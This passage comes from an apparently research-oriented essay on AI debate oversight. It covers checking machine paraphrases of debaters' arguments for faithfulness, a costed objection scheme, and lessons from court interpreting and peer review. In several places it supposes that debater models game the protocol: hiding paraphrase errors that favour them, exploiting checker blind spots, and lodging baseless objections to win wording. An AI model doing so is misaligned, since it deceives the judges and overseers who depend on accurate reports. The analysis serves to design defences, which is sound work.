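GPT-6 Sol is a general language model, while the other two only choose between fixed answers. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could spot contradictions within a text. In that test, jev missed 49% of the contradictions in one set of documents and 81% in a set of step-by-step reasoning, so a good score on one kind of error does not guarantee a good score on another.

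Scores also depend on how researchers obtained the errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scored 99.6% on errors a model had made on request, but between 66% and 69% on errors that models had made naturally. (The score, F1, combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct.) A paraphraser's errors are natural ones, so a developer who tests a checker only on planted changes will probably overrate it.

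*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After the labels were corrected and the ambiguous cases removed, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth among nine models. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 86.0. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck across eleven datasets, with results ranging from 59.2% to 88.0%.

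Detectors are much less accurate on hard cases. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries that existing detectors had disagreed on, and every detector it tested scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. A prompting method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reached 77.5% on the same benchmark.

Splitting texts into claims seems to help. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) paraphrased correct answers and then made them less accurate in four stages. In one answer, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, and then to 1781. Methods that compared the answers claim by claim tracked the growing inaccuracy better than a single prompt that asked a model for a verdict.

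### Hedges, quantifiers and causes

A model can check hedges in both directions only if it treats "probably" as implying "might" but not the reverse. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple questions of this kind, such as whether Savir will probably be at the party if he might be there. The models were right 44.7% of the time on the step from "might" to "probably", below the 50% expected from guessing, and 68.3% of the time on the step from "probably" to "certain".

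Those averages make the task look harder than it needs to be. Many of the 29 models were small, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and half of the questions were phrased negatively. The negative questions ("Does it not follow that...?") caused particular trouble, perhaps because they can sound like requests for agreement. On plainly worded questions, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid inferences but rejected only 64.8% of the invalid ones, so it would let through about a third of such overstatements. A developer can therefore get good results on simple hedges by choosing the model and the question carefully, but debate turns are more complicated than the test's sentences about a party.

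Another method compares the certainty of two texts directly instead of testing entailment. The judge that Belem and colleagues used caught 99 of 100 planted decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases, though natural changes may be harder to catch.

No comparable test seems to exist for changes in quantifiers, such as from "most welds" to "the welds". For causal claims, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-step scale: no stated relationship, association, conditional causation, and causation. A checker could place the original and rewritten claims on this scale and flag any difference. For example, changing "salt is associated with rust" to "salt causes rust" moves the claim up two steps.

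Checkers also raise false alarms over harmless rewording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in ways meant to keep them faithful, then scored both versions with six automatic measures. Logically equivalent negations, such as "not damaged" for "intact", caused some of the largest changes in score. MiniCheck's scores were stable under most kinds of rewording but less so under these negations, especially in legal texts.

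### Why similarity scores miss small changes

Measuring the similarity of the two texts' embeddings takes less compute. Embedding models learn what words mean largely from the words around them, and "is" and "is not" appear in much the same contexts, so the similarity score mostly reflects the topic.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) measured how similar three sentences were to "Global warming is real", according to a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. After they trained the model on examples of negation and hedging, the "hoax" sentence scored 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence scored 0.85. The extra training made the model slightly worse at general tasks.

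The problem is worse for long sentences, because changing one word affects their similarity less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Negating one of them raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98, so no threshold could accept the original pair and reject the pair with the negation. Similarity is still useful in the second step of the check, where a program only has to find which claims are about the same thing.

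### How many flags are real

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a paraphraser rewrites 1,000 claims and 50 of the rewrites (5%) are unfaithful. A checker that catches 80% of these will flag 40. If it wrongly flags 10% of the 950 faithful rewrites, that adds 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are then correct.

The table repeats this calculation with the error rates Liu and colleagues measured. Those rates come from answers and summaries, so they are only a rough guide to the error rates for paraphrases.

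| Checker | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Errors among unflagged rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 274 | 15% | 0.4% |
| jev | 40 | 137 | 22% | 1.3% |
| pplx | 34 | 30 | 53% | 1.7% |

The result also depends on what overseers treat as unfaithful. If they include every slight shift in certainty, as many as 40% of rewrites might count as unfaithful, and about 84% of the flags in the worked example would be correct.

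In a long debate of 20 turns with five claims each, the checker in the worked example would raise 13 or 14 flags, four of them for real errors. The annotators in the study by Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per example, though their documents were often long. At that pace, a person would need almost an hour to review those flags and more than two hours to review GPT-6 Sol's 32. The worked-example checker would miss at least one error in 63% of such debates, compared with 26% for GPT-6 Sol.

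False alarms do much less harm if a flag only makes the paraphraser try again. Overseers could then use a strict checker such as GPT-6 Sol to trigger automatic retries and have people review only the claims that fail repeatedly. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of faithful claims, 41% of faithful five-claim turns would contain at least one flag, so retrying only the flagged sentence saves work compared with retrying the whole turn.

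Retries could noticeably affect verdicts. In the earlier debate with three decisive claims, paraphrasing with a 5% error rate would introduce an error into at least one of them about 14% of the time. If every error ruined the point, that would be close to the 16% at which paraphrasing stopped being worthwhile. Retrying until the worked-example checker raised no flag would lower that 14% to about 3%.

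This assumes that the errors on each attempt are independent. If the paraphraser keeps misreading a sentence and the checker keeps missing the error, retrying won't help. The two should therefore be different models. Debaters in training could also learn to exploit errors that the checker misses, and none of these benchmarks tests for that.

### Letting debaters object

The debater who wrote an argument is well placed to notice when a paraphrase changes one of its claims. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that current models have some ability to detect errors but limited ability to locate and correct them. A debater who objects to a paraphrase could do both.

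Before the judge sees a rewrite, the debater who wrote the original could check it, name any altered claim, quote the original words and propose a correction in the house style. In the footbridge debate, Side A could write, "The rewrite changed 'has probably eaten' to 'has removed'. It should be 'has probably removed'." A reviewer, either a person or a trusted model, would then compare the two passages and decide. The judge should see only the corrected text, since debaters could otherwise use their objections to reach the judge in their own words. People sometimes follow a similar rule in discussion, restating an opponent's view until the opponent accepts it.

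Free objections would invite abuse. A debater loses nothing by objecting to every sentence, which delays the debate, and sometimes the reviewer will wrongly accept more favourable wording. Overseers could charge for each rejected objection. Let p be the chance that the reviewer upholds an objection, b the benefit to the debater if so, and c the price of a rejection. The debater gains from objecting when

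p × b > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose a win is worth 100 points, an upheld objection is worth 5 points whether it is true or baseless, and the reviewer upholds 60% of true objections and 10% of baseless ones. Any penalty between about 0.6 and 7.5 points for a rejected objection then discourages baseless objections but not true ones.

But corrections differ in value. A true objection to a small error might be worth only 1 point, and a penalty above 1.5 points would deter it. A baseless objection that could win a much better wording might be worth 20 points, and only a penalty above 2.2 points would deter it. No single penalty can therefore deter the baseless objection without also deterring the true one. Allowing debaters a fixed number of rejected objections, like the limited challenges in tennis, would at least cap the delay. Debaters would then save their objections for the errors that mattered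 most to them.

A debater will not report a paraphrasing error that favours it, whatever the price of objecting. If half of all errors favour the debater and it reports 80% of the rest, it will report 40% of all errors.

The opponent has a reason to report the other half of the errors, provided it can see the original. Because the debate is zero-sum, almost every error that could change the verdict gives one of the debaters a motive to object. If the opponent also reported 80% of the errors that hurt it, the two debaters together would report 80% of the errors. But the opponent may also call a faithful sentence overstated in order to weaken it, so the reviewer has to examine the opponent's objections just as carefully.

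When a reviewer can't settle an objection, the safest correction is to restore the original words. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) automates a similar choice for fact-checking. It rewrites informal claims from conversations in plainer language, then uses two-way entailment and a similarity score to choose between the rewrite and the original. In a debate, restoring whole sentences would let debaters bypass the paraphraser by objecting until their own phrasing came back. The reviewer should therefore restore as little as possible, such as the word "probably" or the condition "unless the river rises above the lower anchor".

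People should also check a random sample of rewrites that drew neither a flag nor an objection, since these include errors that everyone missed. If they checked 300 and found none unfaithful, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. But people find it hard to confirm that nothing has changed. Three of the researchers in Belem and colleagues' study labelled 150 pairs of sentences. Their agreement was about 0.74 for pairs with a planted change in certainty but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equally certain.

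The whole objection procedure is untested. No published experiment seems to have asked authors to review machine paraphrases of their own arguments and report changes in meaning, and none has measured how debaters respond when each objection counts against them. The closest evidence, an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, is discouraging because the models' versions distorted the writers' opinions even though the writers could edit them. But those writers were not asked to look for changes and had nothing to lose by missing them.

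Researchers could test objections as a check on rewrites without training any debaters. People would write opposing arguments, a model would paraphrase them, and the researchers would plant changes in some of the rewrites, with half of the changes favouring the author. Each writer would then review both sides' rewrites, first for a flat fee and later for a bonus if their side won. Comparing the two rounds would show how many true objections the bonus suppressed and how many false ones it produced.

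## Studies of court interpreters, blind review and house styles

A court interpreter relays a witness's testimony to a jury, much as a paraphraser would relay a debater's arguments to a judge. Jurors who don't know the witness's language depend on the interpreter's words, so researchers can study what happens when an intermediary changes how a speaker comes across. Blind review and editorial house styles are looser comparisons, because blind review hides who wrote a text without rewording it, and editors usually let authors see their changes.

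### Powerful and powerless speech

The research on interpreters builds on earlier work about witnesses who spoke for themselves. Conley, O'Barr and Lind, in *The Power of Language*, analysed more than 150 hours of recordings from criminal trials in North Carolina in 1974. They called one style of speech "powerless" because it was full of hedges, hesitations, polite forms, rising intonation and intensifiers such as "definitely". Poor and less educated witnesses used it most. A witness using this style might say she had stayed for "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", where the "powerful" version was "Twenty minutes."

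Actors recorded the same testimony in both styles, once with a female witness and once with a male one. Each of 96 students heard one recording and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
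| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |

One answer changed from "Yes, I guess I do" to "Yes" between the two versions, although Conley and colleagues considered the facts in them identical. A fidelity check in debate should flag this as a change in certainty. People can reasonably trust a witness who is sure more than one who is guessing, so some of the difference in truthfulness ratings may not be bias. Rating the hesitant witness as much less intelligent is harder to justify.

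Warning the listeners did not help. In a repeat of the experiment, some participants heard instructions that phrases like "I think that" might be only a habit of speech. The powerful style made the man 2.21 points more convincing with standard instructions and 2.57 points more with the detailed warning. This adds to the case for changing the text itself.

Speech style can affect verdicts as well as impressions. In an experiment described in *Well…ah…*, a prosecution witness testified in English or through a Spanish interpreter. Among jurors who heard the interpreted testimony, 47% voted to convict when it contained no hedges or hesitations, compared with 34% when it contained both.

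A paraphraser can delete hesitations such as "uh" without changing a claim, but it has to keep hedges such as "probably", so it matters which of the two makes the bad impression. *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies* (Hosman, 1989) compared messages with different mixtures of these features. Only the messages low in both hedges and hesitations made a significantly different impression from the fully powerless one. Removing hesitations alone was apparently not enough, so a faithful paraphraser may leave an honest, cautious debater with much of its original disadvantage.

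The powerful style doesn't help every speaker. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich, in *She was quite capable of asserting herself*, use the complainant's testimony in a Canadian rape trial to argue that the link between assertive speech and credibility varies within a community. So overseers can't assume that a brisk, confident house style will seem neutral to every judge.

Dialect gives a clearer case for rewriting, because it has no bearing on whether someone is telling the truth. King and Rickford (2023) describe the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Trayvon Martin who was the last person to speak with him before George Zimmerman killed him. She testified for almost six hours, but her evidence played no part in the jury's deliberations. King and Rickford attribute this to her dialect, African American English.

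The way people write can also put them at a disadvantage. Kendro (2026), in *Lexical Diversity Predicts Juror Perceptions of Written Eyewitness Statements*, had 64 mock jurors rate written statements without telling them which writers were native English speakers. The native speakers' statements received better ratings, even after Kendro adjusted for the variety of their vocabulary. A paraphraser could hide many of the remaining differences, such as grammatical errors, if it understood both writers equally well, but it might not. Kendro cites research in which court reporters transcribed African American English less accurately than mainstream American English, although they only had to write down what they heard.

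### What interpreters do to testimony

For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing Spanish–English interpreting in federal, state and municipal courts and recorded 114 hours of proceedings. The interpreters often changed a speaker's tone. They could make a lawyer sound more polite or a witness less cooperative, and they sometimes added or removed blame by switching between active and passive voice. They also lengthened answers and inserted features of the powerless style. Most of these changes were unconscious, and interpreters generally saw vocabulary as their main difficulty.

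Hale (2002), in *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?*, found that interpreters usually kept the content of an answer but constantly altered its style, including by adding hesitations of their own. Some changes helped the witness and others did harm. A paraphraser could similarly replace the debater's style with its own, which may suit one argument better than another.

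Such changes affect what mock jurors think of the witness. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) reports that the interpreter's choice of polite or plain wording changed listeners' impressions. Gibbons and Grabau (1996), as summarised in the Open University's *Remaining impartial*, give the example of an interpreter who renders a witness's "No" as "No, sir". Listeners rated polite witnesses more favourably, and rated witnesses as less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice. A house style built on phrases like "it is argued that" could therefore make both debaters seem less credible.

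Formal wording raised ratings in Berk-Seligson's experiments, but Conley and colleagues found that a witness who strained to sound formal was less convincing than one who used ordinary formal speech (2.05 versus 3.19). Fluency may explain the difference. The straining witness misused words, such as "comatose" for someone who had only been unconscious, while a professional interpreter's formal English would be correct. A fluent paraphraser would resemble the interpreter, and could make a weak argument sound just as polished.

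Tang (2023), in *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions*, tested the effect of interpreters' style in Taiwan, where members of the public now help decide serious criminal cases and set sentences. Participants listened to a mock trial in which the interpreter spoke in either a powerless or a powerful style. Those who heard the powerless style found the defendant less trustworthy and less convincing, and recommended a longer sentence on average.

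Participants in both groups were generally satisfied with the interpreter. Those who heard the plain version praised it as unemotional and so appropriate for a court, while those who heard the hesitant version praised it for conveying the defendant's feelings. None of them could compare the version they heard with the original, and a debate judge who sees only rewrites could not do so either.

An interpreter's word choice can have a similar effect even when the interpreter doesn't hesitate. Tang describes an experiment by the Japanese researcher Mizuno in which the interpreter used either neutral or incriminating words for the same testimony. Most mock lay judges thought the defendant seemed guiltier when they heard the incriminating version.

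Simply having an interpreter seems to matter less consistently. In *Well…ah…*, the conviction rate did not depend on whether the witness spoke English or used an interpreter, and *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* reports no overall change in mock jurors' perceptions of a defendant. But *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* found differences even with verbatim translation. Its participants, 302 English speakers in one study and 464 Spanish speakers in another, listened to interviews with a child and a teenager.

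### How well interpreters can keep style

In *Specialised Experts in Court*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 professional Mandarin–English interpreters in simulated remote hearings about drug trafficking in Australia. Two raters checked whether each interpreter had kept features such as hedges, fillers, politeness and vulgar language. An interpreter who turned "I think" into a plain assertion lost marks.

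Interpreters who waited for the speaker to pause kept these features better than those who interpreted while the speaker was still talking. More experienced interpreters also did better, with correlations of 0.38 for lawyers' questions and 0.44 for the defendant's answers. Specialised training did not correlate significantly with how well interpreters kept the features. One less experienced interpreter admitted leaving out many fillers because it wasn't clear whether they mattered.

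In a questionnaire, 82% of the interpreters said they would reproduce such features, though intentions are weaker evidence than the recordings. A paraphraser has no speaker to keep up with, so it should avoid mistakes caused by time pressure. It could still treat a meaningful word as filler, as the inexperienced interpreter did.

Even with more time than interpreters have, translators can distort a speaker's style when they reproduce it. Tang summarises a study by Lee that compared interpreters with translators working on the same court testimony. The translators kept more of the witnesses' style, but they made broken or incoherent sentences stand out more than in the original. This is an argument for a neutral version when the style carries no useful information.

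### Why interpreters must not use a house style

Courts generally expect interpreters to preserve a speaker's tone, which a debate paraphraser removes. Taiwan's manual for court interpreters, which Tang describes, requires them to convey the style and attitude of a statement as well as its content. They must keep slang and obscenities and may not simplify an answer. Interpreters who knowingly interpret falsely under oath can face perjury charges.

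Court interpreters have to preserve a witness's manner of speaking because courts treat it as evidence. Conley and colleagues quote a California jury instruction that allows jurors to consider how a witness testifies when they decide whom to believe. If the interpreter tidied up an evasive answer, the jury could no longer judge the evasion. Smoothing foreign-language testimony would also be unfair to English-speaking witnesses, whose hesitations the jurors hear. Debate avoids this unfairness if the same paraphraser rewrites both sides.

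The manner of a statement can contain information that people fail to use. Kendro describes a study by Morgan and colleagues in which trained raters correctly classified only 52% of true statements and 41.7% of false ones. A statistical model that used just the number of words and of distinct words classified 84.4% of the statements correctly, although its errors were split unevenly between true and false statements. True statements tended to be longer and to contain more distinct words.

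A house style that made all turns equally long would erase this cue. But the people in that study were recalling events and had not practised against the raters. A debater can learn to write long, varied answers whether or not they are true. Courts have some of the same problem, since lawyers can rehearse witnesses, as Conley and colleagues recommended. The argument for preserving manner is therefore weaker for debaters in training than for ordinary witnesses, except where the manner is part of the claim, as with hedges.

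Even a correct interpretation can convey something nobody intended. Conley and colleagues found that listeners sometimes thought better of a witness who gave long answers, apparently because they assumed the lawyer trusted the witness to speak freely. A debate judge might likewise look for the paraphraser's opinion in its wording. "Side A claims" could sound doubtful beside "Side B explains", so the house style should introduce both sides with the same verb.

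### Challenging an interpretation

A lawyer who understands both languages can object to an interpretation during the trial and ask the judge to have it corrected. In *Protecting the rights of linguistic minorities*, Grabau and Gibbons (1996) warn that judges are often unprepared for interpreting problems. If nobody notices an error in time, the defendant can appeal. Berk-Seligson reports a sharp rise in appeals based on interpreting mistakes, unqualified interpreters or the failure to provide an interpreter.

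These appeals often fail because the original words are missing. Courts in the United States usually record interpreted testimony only in English, as Tang notes, so the defendant has no original to compare with the English. In one Taiwanese case, a party asked for the recording to check an interpretation, and the court refused because the party had not identified any omission in the transcript. But the transcript contained only the interpreter's version, so the party could not have used it to find omissions.

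Courts also ask whether an error mattered. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected an appeal because the defendant had not shown that the mistake affected the findings of fact, and Australian appeal courts look for an error on a particularly important issue. This limits trivial complaints, but it can be hard to show how a juror would have responded to words they never heard. In debate, overseers could test an error's effect directly by giving the corrected paraphrase to a fresh copy of a model judge.

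If the protocol stored every original turn, debaters could compare it with the paraphrase, whereas a witness who needs an interpreter usually can't check the result. But debaters might also complain about errors for tactical advantage. Tuck (2010), in *Preserving Facts, Form, and Function*, notes that Hermann Göring repeatedly exploited small weaknesses in the interpreting at his Nuremberg trial.

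### Hiding authors in peer review

In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review hides the authors' names as well. For the 2017 meeting of WSDM, a computer science conference, each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, found that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors or from top universities, and by 2.1 for papers from top companies.

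A later experiment, *Nobel and novice* (Huber and colleagues, 2022), ruled out differences in quality by sending all reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only the little-known researcher's name did. The names changed verdicts on identical text, but the experiment did not establish which verdict was right.

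Reviewers can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymized paper. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues and colleagues (2018) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who the authors were. Depending on the conference, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, so anonymization usually worked without anyone rewriting the papers.

These studies support removing labels from debate turns, at least when different models argue the two sides. The reviewers read the authors' own prose, so the studies don't support rewriting the turns.

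### Editors and house styles

Journalists' house styles contain rules for removing loaded language. Reuters, for example, tells its reporters not to use the word "terrorist" in their own voice, though they may quote others who use it. This separates the agency's tone from its sources' claims. A debate paraphraser could treat a debater's accusations the same way, keeping a loaded word in quotation marks if the word itself is in dispute.

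*The Chicago Manual of Style*, a standard American guide, advises book editors to query the author when a change might alter the meaning. The author then reviews the edited text before publication. The same advice would suit ambiguous sentences in a debater's turn.

There is less evidence on how often editing damages meaning. Wates and Campbell (2007), in *Author's version vs. publisher's version*, compared journal articles before and after copy-editing. Most changes were to references or minor points of language and style, and few affected meaning. But they counted changes, not errors introduced by the editors. Editors also work with authors who want the text to be accurate, whereas a debater may not.

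### Restating a view until its owner accepts it

In a 1951 talk, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers proposed that each person in an argument must restate what the previous speaker said, to that speaker's satisfaction, before replying. Anatol Rapoport, who studied conflict, recommended a similar practice in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) and added that each side should identify the conditions under which the other's view would be valid.

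Tuck describes how courts sometimes use two interpreters for a deaf witness who knows little of any language. The first, who is usually also deaf, exchanges gestures with the witness until confident that the witness has understood the question and answered clearly. The first interpreter then signs the answer to the second, who says it in English. The exchange lets the witness correct misunderstandings, but the extra step creates another chance for error.

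Tests of restating have mostly measured how people feel about it. In *Active Listening in Peer Interviews*, Weger, Castle and Emmett (2010) asked trained interviewers to either paraphrase what students said or simply acknowledge it. Students liked the paraphrasing interviewers more but did not feel better understood. The students were not asked to correct the paraphrases, so the experiment did not test Rogers's full rule.

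The speaker's approval of a paraphrase is also a poor safeguard when the speaker wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who popularised Rapoport's rules, advised restating a view so well that the person who holds it wishes they had put it that way. This is generous in a conversation, but a debate paraphraser that met this standard would improve one side's case.

### Which precedents favour rewriting

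The experiments on powerless speech and dialect give the best support for rewriting, because listeners penalised speakers for features unrelated to the facts, even after being warned. Editorial practice also supports it, provided the author can answer queries and see the result, while peer review supports only masking the author's identity.

Court interpreters' rules forbid neutral rewriting because it takes a judgment about credibility away from the jury. The same reasoning would count against hiding a speaker's identity when it bears on credibility, as an expert's qualifications do. Debate can depart from these rules more safely than a court can, because debaters have learned their style in order to win. It has less reason to depart from the requirement to keep hedges, which jurors hold against the speaker.
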